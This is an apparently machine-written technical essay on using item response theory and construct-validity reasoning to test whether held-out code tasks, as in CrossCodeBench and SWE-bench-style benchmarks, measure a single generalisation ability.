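# Using item response theory to test whether held-out code tasks measure one generalisation ability

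## Item response theory, its two assumptions, and construct validity

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing. It explains each answer on a test by the ability of the person answering and the properties of the question. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, treating the AI system as the test-taker. One use concerns code models, which are language models that write, translate or repair programs. Some benchmarks, such as CrossCodeBench, score these models on whole kinds of task that their training left out. For example, a developer might train a model to summarise code and find bugs, then score it on translating Java to Python. If the model does well on this and other untrained kinds of task, its scores might reflect a single ability to generalise, or several abilities that a single figure combines.

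A task is a kind of work with its own input, output and dataset, such as translating Java to Python. An item is one scored problem within a task. A test taker is one system under evaluation, made up of a model, its training, its prompt and any software around it.

### Why average accuracy cannot settle the question

Most benchmarks report average accuracy, the share of items that a model solves. Models with different strengths can have the same average. Suppose a benchmark has two held-out tasks (tasks absent from training), translation and unit-test writing, with 100 items each. Model M solves 90 translation items and 10 unit-test items, model N solves 10 translation items and 90 unit-test items, and a third model solves 50 of each. All three score 50 per cent. The average also depends on the mix of items. If there were twice as many translation items and the success rates stayed the same,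 M would score 63 per cent and N 37 per cent.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, make a similar complaint about coding agents, which are models that work on a codebase through tools over many steps. Agents fail on different items of one benchmark for different reasons, and a single solve rate merges those failures. Accuracy also gives every item the same weight, as Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, and that includes items with a wrong answer key.

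An average can be computed for any set of items, even a spelling test combined with a driving test, so it can't show that the items measure a single ability. Evidence for that has to come from the pattern of successes and failures across many test takers, and interpreting the pattern requires a model of how success depends on ability.

### From ability to a chance of success

The simplest such model gives each test taker one number, its ability θ (theta), and each item one number, its difficulty b. Let X be 1 if the test taker solves the item and 0 if it fails. The chance of success, given θ, is

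P(X = 1 | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between θ and b matters. A gap of zero gives a chance of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of −1 gives 0.27. This is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model, and Ge and colleagues use it to analyse coding agents on four benchmarks. If it holds, and every test taker attempts the same items, the number of items solved contains everything the results can reveal about θ. Accuracy and ability then rank the test takers identically.

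Items may also differ in how sharply they separate strong test takers from weak ones. The two-parameter logistic model adds a positive number a, the item's discrimination:

P(X = 1 | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Difficulty is still the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. Discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point, where the slope is a/4. The plot of this chance against θ is called the item characteristic curve.

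Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, supports the extra parameter with data from five multiple-choice and written tests that 3,805 people had taken. Within a test, the correlations between success on each item and the total score had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.12. Sampling error alone would have produced less than 0.02, so the items differed in discrimination. Birnbaum also showed that in the two-parameter model, the results inform the estimate of θ only through a weighted score, which is the sum of the discriminations of the solved items. When everyone attempts the same items, solving a hard item therefore adds no more to this score than solving an easy one of equal discrimination. Difficulty affects the comparison when test takers attempt different items.

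Here are two items under the two-parameter model:

| Ability θ | Chance on item A (a = 1, b = 0) | Chance on item B (a = 2, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The curves cross at θ = 2, so which item is harder depends on the model's ability. A is easier below that point and B is easier above it, even though B has the larger b. The parameter b orders items by the ability at which the chance of success reaches one half, whereas pass rates order them by how often a particular pool of models solved them. A leaderboard of weak models and a leaderboard of strong ones can therefore put A and B in opposite orders even if the data contain no errors and the items measure only one ability. Rasch curves all have the same steepness, so they never cross.

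Some items also reward luck. The three-parameter logistic model adds a floor c, the chance of success for a test taker with very low ability:

P(X = 1 | θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

At θ = b the chance of success is now (1 + c)/2. When the task is to say whether a function contains a bug, random guessing succeeds half the time, so c is near 0.5 and the chance at θ = b is about 0.75. When the task is to write a working program, c is close to zero. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, also add an upper limit on the chance of success, for items that even the most able models sometimes fail.

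All these models give a test taker one ability. The multidimensional form allows several, θ₁ to θₖ, with a separate discrimination for each:

P(X = 1 | θ₁, …, θₖ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + … + aₖθₖ + d)))

The number d sets how easy the item is overall; with one ability it equals −ab. Because the abilities enter as a sum, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This assumption about how models solve problems may be wrong for an item that requires both knowledge of Java and an understanding of the algorithm.

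### How much an item reveals

An item that every model solves says nothing about which of them is better. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity, puts a number on this. For a two-parameter item it is

I(θ) = a² P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of success at θ. The value peaks at θ = b, where it equals a²/4. For item A the peak is 0.25 and for item B it is 1.00. B reveals more than A even at θ = 0, where A is at its best: 0.42 against 0.25.

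If results on different items are independent once θ is fixed, the total information is the sum of the information from each item. With many items, the standard error of the estimate of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that total, so a standard error of 0.2 requires a total of 25. That takes 25 items like B at θ = 1, or 100 items like A at θ = 0.

The most informative items change as models improve. When Hofmann and colleagues raised a simulated model's ability from θ = −7 to θ = +7 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the most informative items shifted from very easy to very hard. Real benchmarks can become too easy for the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues analysed eleven benchmarks, including two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had estimated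 abilities well above 3.0. The analysis used only twelve models, too few to trust the parameters of any single item, but the gap is wide. If the items in a held-out task were that far from the models' abilities, near-equal scores would be weak evidence that the models generalise equally well.

### History

In *Item Response Theory*, Sijtsma and Junker (2006) identify Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of how people compare stimuli as the theory's main probabilistic forerunner. Frederic Lord described the curve linking ability to success in 1952, using the cumulative normal distribution. Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model in 1960, and Birnbaum worked out the logistic versions in 1968. The logistic curve is easier to handle than the normal one and stays within 0.01 of it when ability is multiplied by 1.7. Some texts keep the 1.7 in the formula, which changes the reported values of *a*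 by that factor. Ge and colleagues credit Lalor and colleagues (2016) with the first use in natural language processing, which replaced accuracy with estimated ability as the measure of a system. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2019) applied the theory to machine-learning classifiers, and Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) applied it to leaderboards. Hofmann and colleagues cite Rodriguez and colleagues for choosing items adaptively when a system has few results.

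### Local independence and unidimensionality

Write X₁, …, Xₙ for one test taker's results on n items, and x₁, …, xₙ for any particular pattern of ones and zeros. Local independence holds when the chance of the whole pattern, at a given θ, is the product of the separate chances:

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ | θ) = P(X₁ = x₁ | θ) × … × P(Xₙ = xₙ | θ)

Local independence means that, at a fixed θ, success on one item gives no information about success on another. If a model with θ = 1 solves item A with probability 0.73 and item B with probability 0.50, it therefore solves both with probability 0.37. Across a pool of models with different abilities, results on different items are usually correlated, because strong models solve most items and weak models solve few. Among models of equal θ, that correlation should disappear.

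Sijtsma and Junker call a set of items unidimensional when a single θ is enough to make the same product hold and the chance of success on each item never falls as θ rises. They call the second condition monotonicity. It matters because, they report, without some restriction on the curves relating success to θ or on the distribution of ability, a model of this kind fits any data, which makes "one ability" an empty claim.

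A single item cannot test the claim either. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, and Birnbaum observed that any rising curve for one item can define the scale. Once that item has fixed the scale, data can contradict the curve assumed for any other item.

Monotonicity also implies that if M has a higher θ than N, M has at least as good a chance as N on every item. Although the order of items by difficulty can change with ability, as it did for A and B, the order of models should be the same on every item, except by luck. M solved 90 per cent of the translation items and 10 per cent of the test-writing items, and N did the reverse, which a single θ for each model cannot explain. Real cases are rarely this clear, because two abilities that rise together from model to model will seldom reverse the models' order on any item. The evidence for a second ability then has to come from tests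 of local independence.

For example, suppose two items both involve Java, and success on each depends on general coding ability θ₁ and knowledge of Java θ₂, with both discriminations equal to 1 and d = 0. Among models with θ₁ = 0, suppose half have θ₂ = 2 and half have θ₂ = −2. Models with θ₂ = 2 solve each item with probability 0.88, and those with θ₂ = −2 solve each with probability 0.12. Given both abilities, the results on the two items are independent.

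An analyst who leaves θ₂ out of the model sees a pass rate of 0.50 on each item. Under local independence, the analyst would expect a quarter of these models to solve both. The actual share is about 0.40, the average of 0.88² and 0.12², so a model that has solved one item has a 79 per cent chance of solving the other, not the expected 50. Leaving out θ₂ makes the items dependent, and adding it to the model removes that dependence. Sijtsma and Junker describe the general procedure as adding abilities until local independence holds as nearly as possible. The number of dimensions is the smallest number of abilities needed to achieve this.

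An omitted ability shows up in this way only if at least two items depend on it and models with the same θ₁ differ in it. If every model in the pool had known Java equally well, the two items would have looked unidimensional. Unidimensionality therefore depends on both the items and the pool of test takers, and a finding about one generation of code models may not hold for the next.

Dependence can also arise when people learn during a test or when several questions concern the same short story. Similarly, if two code items come from one repository, a single misreading of the project could cause failures on both. Yen's Q3, a statistic for finding such pairs, is covered later with the other checks on linked items.

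Local independence in its strict form requires the joint probability of a set of responses at fixed θ to equal the product of the individual response probabilities. A weaker version requires only that each pair of items have zero covariance at fixed θ. William Stout introduced a still weaker version, essential independence, which requires only that the average size of those covariances shrink towards zero as the test grows longer. Essential independence allows small clusters of related items around one dominant ability, which is probably the most we can hope for from a benchmark built from many code datasets.

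Researchers often assume a single dimension without testing it. Zhou and colleagues fitted one ability across their eleven benchmarks, which run from grade-school mathematics to programming, and cited earlier work for the assumption. Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability to six benchmarks together and got worse results than with a separate model for each. This doesn't rule out a single ability, because their multidimensional models also did worse, and they were judging how useful the estimates were, not how many abilities the data contain. Neither study establishes whether even its own items measure one ability.

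### Construct validity

If one θ fits the held-out items, the analyst knows that they have something in common but must still justify calling it "generalisation". Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call a postulated attribute of this sort a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. The issue arises when there is no adequate independent measure to check the score against. An employer can compare a typing test with actual typing, but there is no agreed independent measure of a code model's ability to generalise.

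Cronbach and Meehl propose testing construct validity the way one tests any scientific theory. The researcher states a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect the construct to observable things and to other constructs, then derives predictions from it and checks whether they come true. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a supposed test of anxiety correlates with sweating under threat of failure and with other people's ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class. For a generalisation ability, one prediction might be that the score rises when developers train on a wider variety of tasks. A reader who rejects the theory can also reject the validation.

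They also warn against overinterpreting internal consistency. Strong correlations between items support a construct only if the theory behind the construct predicts them, and high consistency can even lower validity. A generalisation ability would produce a clean single dimension in an item response model, but so would a set of held-out items that all mainly rewarded careful attention to the required output format.

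Their remarks on coaching carry over even more readily to models. When coaching raises a pupil's test score, the test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the pupil's schoolwork also improves, and a poor one if only the score does. Similarly, if held-out tasks measure generalisation ability, a model that gains from tuning on material resembling them should also improve on untrained work unlike that material.

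Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, split the evidence for a test's validity into two kinds. Convergent validity means that independent methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that measurements of different traits do not agree too closely. Both are necessary because every test combines a trait with a method, and two tests can agree merely because they share the method. Campbell and Fiske therefore propose measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

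An animal experiment that they reanalyse shows the danger. The experimenter measured hunger and thirst with an activity wheel and again with an obstruction box. Hunger and thirst on the wheel correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each wheel measure correlated with a repeat of itself. Hunger on the wheel and hunger in the box correlated at only 0.48, which suggests that the wheel scores depended heavily on the method of measurement.

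Scores on code tasks can also agree because the tasks share a prompt template, a scoring rule or a programming language. Convergent evidence for a generalisation ability would therefore be agreement between held-out tasks that differ in all three. Discriminant evidence requires comparing that ability with ordinary coding skill. If held-out scores rank models exactly as scores on trained tasks do, and predict nothing further, it is hard to justify treating generalisation as a separate ability.

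Correlations can put rough limits on the overlap. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the test is irrelevant to creativity. The same calculation would work for a generalisation score only if generalisation were defined as wholly separate from skill on trained tasks, which few developers would accept.

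Benchmark designers have been slow to adopt these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2 per cent compared their results with another benchmark for a similar phenomenon. About a fifth required answers in a specific output format, so a model that can do the task may still score low because it struggles with the format.

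## What a held-out task split claims to measure

To build *CrossCodeBench*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked eleven graduate students to list every code dataset they had used, then found more by following citations and searching sites such as GitHub. They divided the resulting 66 datasets into 216 tasks, with about 54 million items in 18 programming languages.

### How CrossCodeBench divides its tasks

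A task in CrossCodeBench is a category of work paired with one dataset. Tasks in each of the 28 categories share an intent, such as fixing bugs. The broadest grouping is the type, which depends only on the form of the input and output. The seven types are classification, filling in blanks, translation, generation, summarisation, type prediction and question answering. Classification and generation also have sub-types. Bug fixing and mutant generation (adding small faults to working code) have opposite aims but belong to the same sub-type, rewriting, because both turn a piece of code into an altered version.

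Each task has a short description (such as "Detect swapped operands"), a longer definition, and examples of correct and incorrect answers. Every input and output is text, so one model can attempt all the tasks.

A held-out task split assigns some tasks to training and reserves others for evaluation. Niu and colleagues made ten splits at three levels:

| Level | Held-out tasks | Evaluation tasks | Training tasks, intra-type | Training tasks, inter-type |
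|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Clone detection | 1 | 20 | 215 |
| Category | Bug fixing | 9 | 44 | 207 |
| Sub-type | Multi-label classification | 4 | 17 | 212 |
| Sub-type | Code-to-text generation | 2 | 51 | 214 |
| Type | Translation | 94 | none | 122 |
| Type | Question answering | 2 | none | 214 |

The ten splits use six evaluation sets. Four of the sets appear in two splits each, once with intra-type training, which uses only other tasks of the same type, and once with inter-type training, which uses all the other tasks. Translation and question answering are whole types, so only inter-type training is possible for them. The held-out generation sub-type is code-to-text in the paper's tables but rewriting at one point in its text. No training task shares a source dataset with an evaluation task in the same split, though similar data may have appeared in the models' pre-training.

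### High floors and invalid answers

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a few base models on each split, using at most 10,000 items per training task, and tested them on 500 items per held-out task. One of the base models was CodeT5, a language model pre-trained on code and ordinary text. For classification tasks, they report exact match, the percentage of outputs identical to the correct label. For the other tasks, they report measures of text overlap such as BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when an output shares more short word sequences with a reference answer.

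They also scored two shortcuts that require no learning. One copies the output of a randomly chosen example, and the other copies the item's own input. To estimate an upper limit, they trained CodeT5 directly on the held-out tasks. Here are CodeT5's results when the prompt contained the task definition and correct examples:

| Held-out tasks | Better shortcut | Intra-type training | Inter-type training | Trained on the task itself | Share of gap closed |
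|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection (exact match) | 50.00 | 20.89 | 56.33 | 78.49 | 22% |
| Bug fixing (BLEU) | 40.51 | 48.33 | 61.89 | 73.41 | 65% |
| Multi-label classification (exact match) | 10.75 | 5.57 | 15.95 | 63.23 | 10% |
| Code-to-text (BLEU) | 2.52 | 8.35 | 15.40 | 28.11 | 50% |
| Translation (BLEU) | 45.44 | none | 52.05 | 72.26 | 25% |
| Question answering (BLEU) | 3.29 | none | 17.95 | 37.46 | 43% |

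The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the gap between the shortcut and inter-type scores divided by the gap between the shortcut and direct-training scores. Clone detection and translation are among CodeT5's three best results by raw score but among its three worst by this ratio. The rescaling is rough, since a BLEU point may be harder to gain at one level than at another, but the raw scores clearly depend a lot on how well the shortcut does.

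In clone detection, the model has to say whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Copying an example's label is right half the time, yet CodeT5 scored only 20.89% after intra-type training. Niu and colleagues looked through the outputs and found that the fine-tuned models often wrote something other than a permitted label. The score is therefore a product:

exact match = (share of answers that are valid labels) × (accuracy among valid answers)

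A score of 20.89% could come from a model that gives a valid label 42% of the time and picks it at random, or from one that gives a valid label only 21% of the time but is always right when it does. The rise to 56.33% is also ambiguous. If accuracy among valid answers was 56.33% throughout, the whole gain came from the share of valid answers rising from 37% to 100%. In that case, inter-type training taught CodeT5 to give valid labels without making it better at detecting clones.

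The three-parameter item response model would set the minimum chance of a correct answer on a two-label item at about 0.5, but that minimum holds only for test takers that reliably pick one of the two labels.

Translation scores are hard to interpret because the baseline is high. Copying the input scores 45.44 BLEU, probably because programming languages share many names, keywords and punctuation marks. The best cross-task score is only 6.61 points higher. Fine-tuning raised the score of Tk-Instruct, a model built to follow written instructions, from 17.31 to 45.49, but this is about the same as copying, so the gain need not reflect better generalisation.

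Niu and colleagues conclude that cross-task learning gives models "real cross-task capability", because the best fine-tuned model beat both shortcuts on every split except the two intra-type classification splits. This result rules out only those two shortcuts, since a model that copied its input and then replaced a few keywords might beat them too.

### What has replaced these models and metrics

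The results are now mainly of historical interest. The largest model in the main comparison had 3 billion parameters, and Niu and colleagues could not get access to GPT-3. Evaluation has also moved from measuring text overlap to running the code. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes a shift from early suites of short functions and statements, such as CodeXGLUE, to benchmarks that execute programs or draw on real repositories.

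*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) lists nine benchmarks from the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest frontier models in October 2026. The list does not include CrossCodeBench. Seven of the eight benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues could analyse report a pass rate, the share of solutions that meet the acceptance criteria, which usually means passing tests. Copying the input no longer earns credit on such a benchmark, because unchanged code fails the tests for the missing behaviour.

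Researchers who train coding agents still use held-out tasks. They typically train an agent on one kind of work and evaluate it on SWE-bench (resolving reported issues in a repository), SWT-Bench (writing tests that reproduce an issue) and Commit-0 (building a library from scratch). The format of the training examples can also affect performance on the held-out tasks. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a function in a repository and write a comment there, which improved their SWE-bench performance. When the training examples instead had the agent state its plan in a message without editing any files, SWE-bench performance collapsed.

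Newer studies sometimes report enough to separate format from skill. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general project building, without any issue-resolution examples. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of issues, rose from 1.8% to 8.6%, and the share of items on which it submitted an empty patch fell from 45.8% to 22.6%. Among non-empty patches, success rose from about 3% to 11%. Had that rate not changed, the drop in empty patches would have raised the overall score to only about 2.6%, so most of the gain came from better patches. CrossCodeBench's published scores don't support the same conclusion for clone detection.

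### Three readings of "cross-task generalisation ability"

"Generalisation ability" can refer to how well a model performs on unseen tasks, how much it gains from training on other tasks, or a factor common to all unseen tasks that is distinct from general coding ability. Different evidence would count against the claim in each case.

Proficiency is the easiest to measure. A model's score on a sample of unseen tasks estimates its average score on a wider population of such tasks, whether or not a single ability explains the scores. That estimate may be all a developer needs to choose a model for unfamiliar work. The claim fails if a fresh sample of unseen tasks ranks the models differently, or if models stop succeeding when someone rewords the prompt.

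The claim also depends on which population of tasks the sample represents. CrossCodeBench has 112 distinct evaluation tasks, and 94 of them are translation, so translation would make up 84% of an average over tasks. That proportion results from which datasets the team found and how they divided them, and is weak evidence of what new tasks programmers are likely to bring to a model.

Training gain is the difference between a model's performance with the training and its performance without it. It can rank models differently than proficiency does. On the Lite version of SWT-Bench, Xie and colleagues report that training on their own tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.72% to 2.90%, while training on R2E-Gym, a set of issue-resolution examples, lowered a 32-billion-parameter model from 9.42% to 3.26%. Neither model had trained on writing tests. The larger model is still slightly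 more proficient after training, but its training gain is negative.

A claimed gain does not hold if the model does no better after training than before, or if practice in the output format alone improves it as much. Gains on some unseen tasks and losses on others would count against a general benefit. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on R2E-Gym improved from 8.34% to 11.56% on Commit-0, but its score on SWT-Bench fell. Such losses can be hard to detect in small models because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a 7-billion-parameter model that solves almost no test-writing items can hardly score lower.

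Another problem with using CrossCodeBench as evidence of training gain is that its inter-type training sets contain more tasks and more data than its intra-type sets, so a better score might come from variety or from quantity. Niu and colleagues varied the training scope further for bug fixing, but that experiment is mostly relevant to what the shared factor might be.

The common-factor reading makes the strongest claim. It can be written as

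score on a task = λg + γh + remainder

where g is general strength at code, h is the ability to generalise beyond that strength, and λ and γ are the task's dependence on each. On this reading γ is positive for every unseen task and zero for tasks in the model's training. In an analysis of both kinds of task, g would be a general factor, on which all the items depend, and h a group factor, which only some of them share.

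Suppose that, across a pool of models, scores on two unseen tasks each correlate at 0.8 with g. If the tasks share only g, their scores should correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a correlation near that value would be evidence against h. A correlation of 0.80 would suggest that the tasks share something besides g, but a common programming language or prompt template could explain it as well as h could.

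A noisy measure of g can also create a false surplus. If the measure correlates at only 0.7 with each unseen task, the expected correlation between the tasks falls to 0.49. The true correlation of 0.64 then looks too high, even though h doesn't exist.

Scores on unseen tasks alone cannot separate g from h, because both affect every item. Separating them also requires the same models' scores on trained tasks. Niu and colleagues report only held-out scores, so their published results cannot test the common-factor reading, and adding more models would not help.

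Accurately predicting performance on unseen tasks would not establish h either, because two existing approaches do this without a separate ability to generalise. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes predicting a model's success on new items by comparing its profile of several abilities with each item's demands. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a statistical model that included several capabilities predicted scores on held-out subtasks of a reasoning benchmark.

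### Expected accuracy or latent parameter

These readings also draw on different ideas of what a capability is. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators who treat a score as evidence of capability are assuming a theory of capability, usually without stating it. Most reports implicitly use classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error, and capability is the average over a distribution of items. Item response theory instead treats capability as an ability parameter, θ, so two models with equal accuracy can differ in ability.

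Jo and Wilson compared the two approaches on seven open models and eight language tasks. The rankings of models mostly agreed, but the estimates did not always match. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on the one with harder items.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by expected performance. A model has a capability if its average score, over a distribution of queries and a distribution of prompts, is significantly above a baseline and robust to minor changes in wording. This definition suits proficiency well. It also requires the evaluator to choose a baseline. For CrossCodeBench's translation tasks, a sensible baseline would be 45.44 BLEU, not zero.

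*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) argues for making θ the main indicator. An average score depends on the mix of items, and a rise from 98% to 100% need not represent the same improvement as a rise from 50% to 52%. Estimates of θ adjust for difficulty and come with a standard error, but these advantages depend on the item response model being right. If translation and test writing require different abilities, a single θ, like an average score, is a mixture that depends on the choice of items, and it is harder to interpret than a percentage.

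The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the clone-detection results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On this account, a model that can distinguish clones but answers with the wrong word might have the capability even though its expected exact-match score is low. An item response model fitted to exact-match results would not resolve this difference, because its θ would include skill at giving valid labels.

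Jo and Wilson also describe alternatives to representing capability as a single number. In a cognitive diagnostic model, capability is a list of skills that the test taker has or has not mastered, and an item may require several skills at once. Such a model may suit translation from Java to Python, which requires knowing both languages.

They warn that all these theories treat departures from capability as random, whereas changes of prompt, settings or context shift a model's results systematically. In CrossCodeBench, for example, CodeT5 with inter-type training scored 18.80% on clone detection when the prompt had only a short description, 30.03% with four examples added, and 56.33% with a full definition and examples. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately for each kind of prompt. Changing the prompt had as large an effect as changing the training scope. Each task has a single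 definition, so an unclear one could affect all 500 of its items.

Jo and Wilson discuss two reasons some researchers consider this much theory unnecessary. One is that benchmarks are engineering tools, for which speed and standard scores matter most. The other is that predicting real-world outcomes matters more than interpreting scores. Jo and Wilson accept both uses but argue that evaluators still make assumptions about which variation is noise, and that these assumptions cause trouble when others reuse the scores to make broader claims. Their argument is persuasive for the common-factor reading, but a developer who only wants to know which of two training sets produces the better agent can use average scores on tasks that matter to their users.

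*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), following the validity theorist Michael Kane, distinguishes theoretical properties from measurable attributes. The common factor is a theoretical property, so inferring it from test scores requires a theory and evidence for that theory, as Cronbach and Meehl argued.

### How benchmark designers define and justify their constructs

Designers often provide neither. Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024, and found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined the phenomenon they aimed to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% concerned phenomena whose meaning is contested or unclear. In 61.2% of cases the phenomenon combined several sub-abilities, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

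Their count of benchmarks with evidence of construct validity, a little over half, is also generous because it includes cases where the designers only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The individual percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52, where 1 is perfect).

Newer coding benchmarks have much the same problem. Berndt and colleagues found an explicit statement of the construct in only two of the eight they analysed, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual. For the rest, they had to infer labels such as "bug fixing capability" from the items. They did not check how thoroughly the designers had validated the benchmarks' scores, and they left the question of how many factors underlie coding ability to future work.

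Niu and colleagues define cross-task generalisation as performance on tasks that a model has not seen before. This definition specifies a test condition but leaves open whether one ability or several produce the results. Their discussion of construct validity covers only overlap between the evaluation data and data the models had already seen. Such overlap could invalidate the scores, but removing it would not show that clone detection and translation measure the same ability.

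Bean and colleagues recommend testing format skills separately and allowing retries, so that evaluators can tell whether a model failed at the task or at the format. For CrossCodeBench, an evaluator could restrict classification outputs to the permitted labels, or report both the share of answers that are valid and the accuracy of those valid answers.

### What a single-ability claim commits its author to

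Anyone who claims that held-out scores reflect one ability to generalise, beyond general strength at code, is committed to several statements that data could contradict:

1. New unseen tasks from the stated population depend on the same ability. A new task on which success is unrelated to the estimated ability would count against the claim.
2. The shared dimension remains after evaluators account for invalid answers and for what shortcuts can score.
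3. Monotonicity holds, so no item favours less able models consistently over repeated runs.
4. Local independence holds, even between items from the same task, dataset or split.
5. An item is equally difficult for all models of the same ability, including those whose training came closer to the task.
6. Unseen tasks have something in common that scores on trained tasks do not explain, after allowing for measurement error in those scores.
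7. Unseen tasks still agree about which models are better when they differ in programming language, prompt format and scoring rule.
8. Training that increases the ability does not lower performance on any unseen task. The R2E-Gym results, with a gain on Commit-0 and a loss on SWT-Bench, are evidence against a single ability covering those two tasks, provided that the changes are larger than chance would produce.

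## Building the table of results: test takers, items and scores

Checking any of these statements requires a response matrix, a table with one row per test taker, one column per item and a score in each cell. The table's design limits what later analysis can find. For example, if no test taker has attempted both clone detection and translation, no statistical analysis of the results can show whether the two tasks depend on the same ability.

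### Test takers in CrossCodeBench

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned their models separately for each of the ten splits. The CodeT5 models for the clone-detection and translation splits started from the same pretrained model, but they were fine-tuned on different tasks and have different weights, so they are two test takers.

Each split has 16 fine-tuned conditions, which come from only three base models. CodeT5 and PLBART, another model pre-trained on code, each appear with seven kinds of prompt, and Tk-Instruct appears with two. Over ten splits that makes 160 fine-tuned test takers, if the three random seeds behind each published score count as one. Each of them attempted only the held-out tasks of its own split:

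| Held-out tasks | Items | Fine-tuned test takers |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 500 | 32 |
| Bug fixing | 4,500 | 32 |
| Multi-label classification | 2,000 | 32 |
| Code-to-text | 1,000 | 32 |
| Translation | 47,000 | 16 |
| Question answering | 1,000 | 16 |

No fine-tuned test taker attempted more than one of these sets. In a matrix of all 160 test takers and all 56,000 items, only 11 per cent of the cells would hold a score. The results could show whether the nine bug-fixing tasks rank models alike, but they couldn't provide a correlation between bug fixing and translation. Only two language models, both versions of Tk-Instruct, attempted all six sets without further fine-tuning, and two test takers are too few for a correlation.

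CodeT5 with a given prompt is not strictly one test taker across all the splits, because each split trains it on different tasks. With inter-type training, treating it as one might be a fair approximation for some pairs of splits. The clone-detection version trained on 215 tasks and the bug-fixing version on 207, and they have 206 in common. But each trained on the task held out from the other. With intra-type training, the two versions have no training tasks in common, because one trained only on classification and the other only on generation.

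An easier fix would be to use the intra-type models for more tasks. The clone-detection version trained on 20 classification tasks, so bug fixing, code-to-text, translation and question answering are also new to it. Based on the published task counts, each intra-type model could be tested on between 103 and 111 of the 112 evaluation tasks without having trained on them. An analyst would first have to check again for shared source datasets, since Niu and colleagues ruled out such overlap only within each split. A model trained only to output labels might also answer a translation request with a label, which would fill much of the matrix with failures.

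For a new study, the simplest design uses the same task split for every model. The researcher holds out tasks of several types, trains every base model on the rest, and scores each one on all the held-out tasks. Scoring the models on fresh items from the trained tasks as well provides the comparison needed for the common-factor interpretation.

A rotated design, in which different models hold out different tasks but every model attempts every task, provides more information. The researcher records in each cell whether the model had trained on that task. Each task is then new to some models and familiar to others, which helps separate its difficulty from the benefit of training on it. If scoring every model on every task costs too much, a few tasks that every model holds out and attempts can still connect the blocks of results.

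### Models and their scaffolds

A coding agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, prompts and retries. Each agent's row in the table therefore represents one combination of model and scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) estimates how much each part contributes, using 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified. Every run covered the same 500 items, so the response matrix has no gaps, but the pairing of models with scaffolds is very uneven. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model.

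Bulut writes the ability of a run as a sum:

θ = μ + γ + δ

Here μ belongs to the model, γ to the scaffold and δ to the particular pair. The analysis treats each term as a draw from a normal distribution and estimates the three variances. Dividing each variance by their total gives the following shares:

| Results | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
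| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

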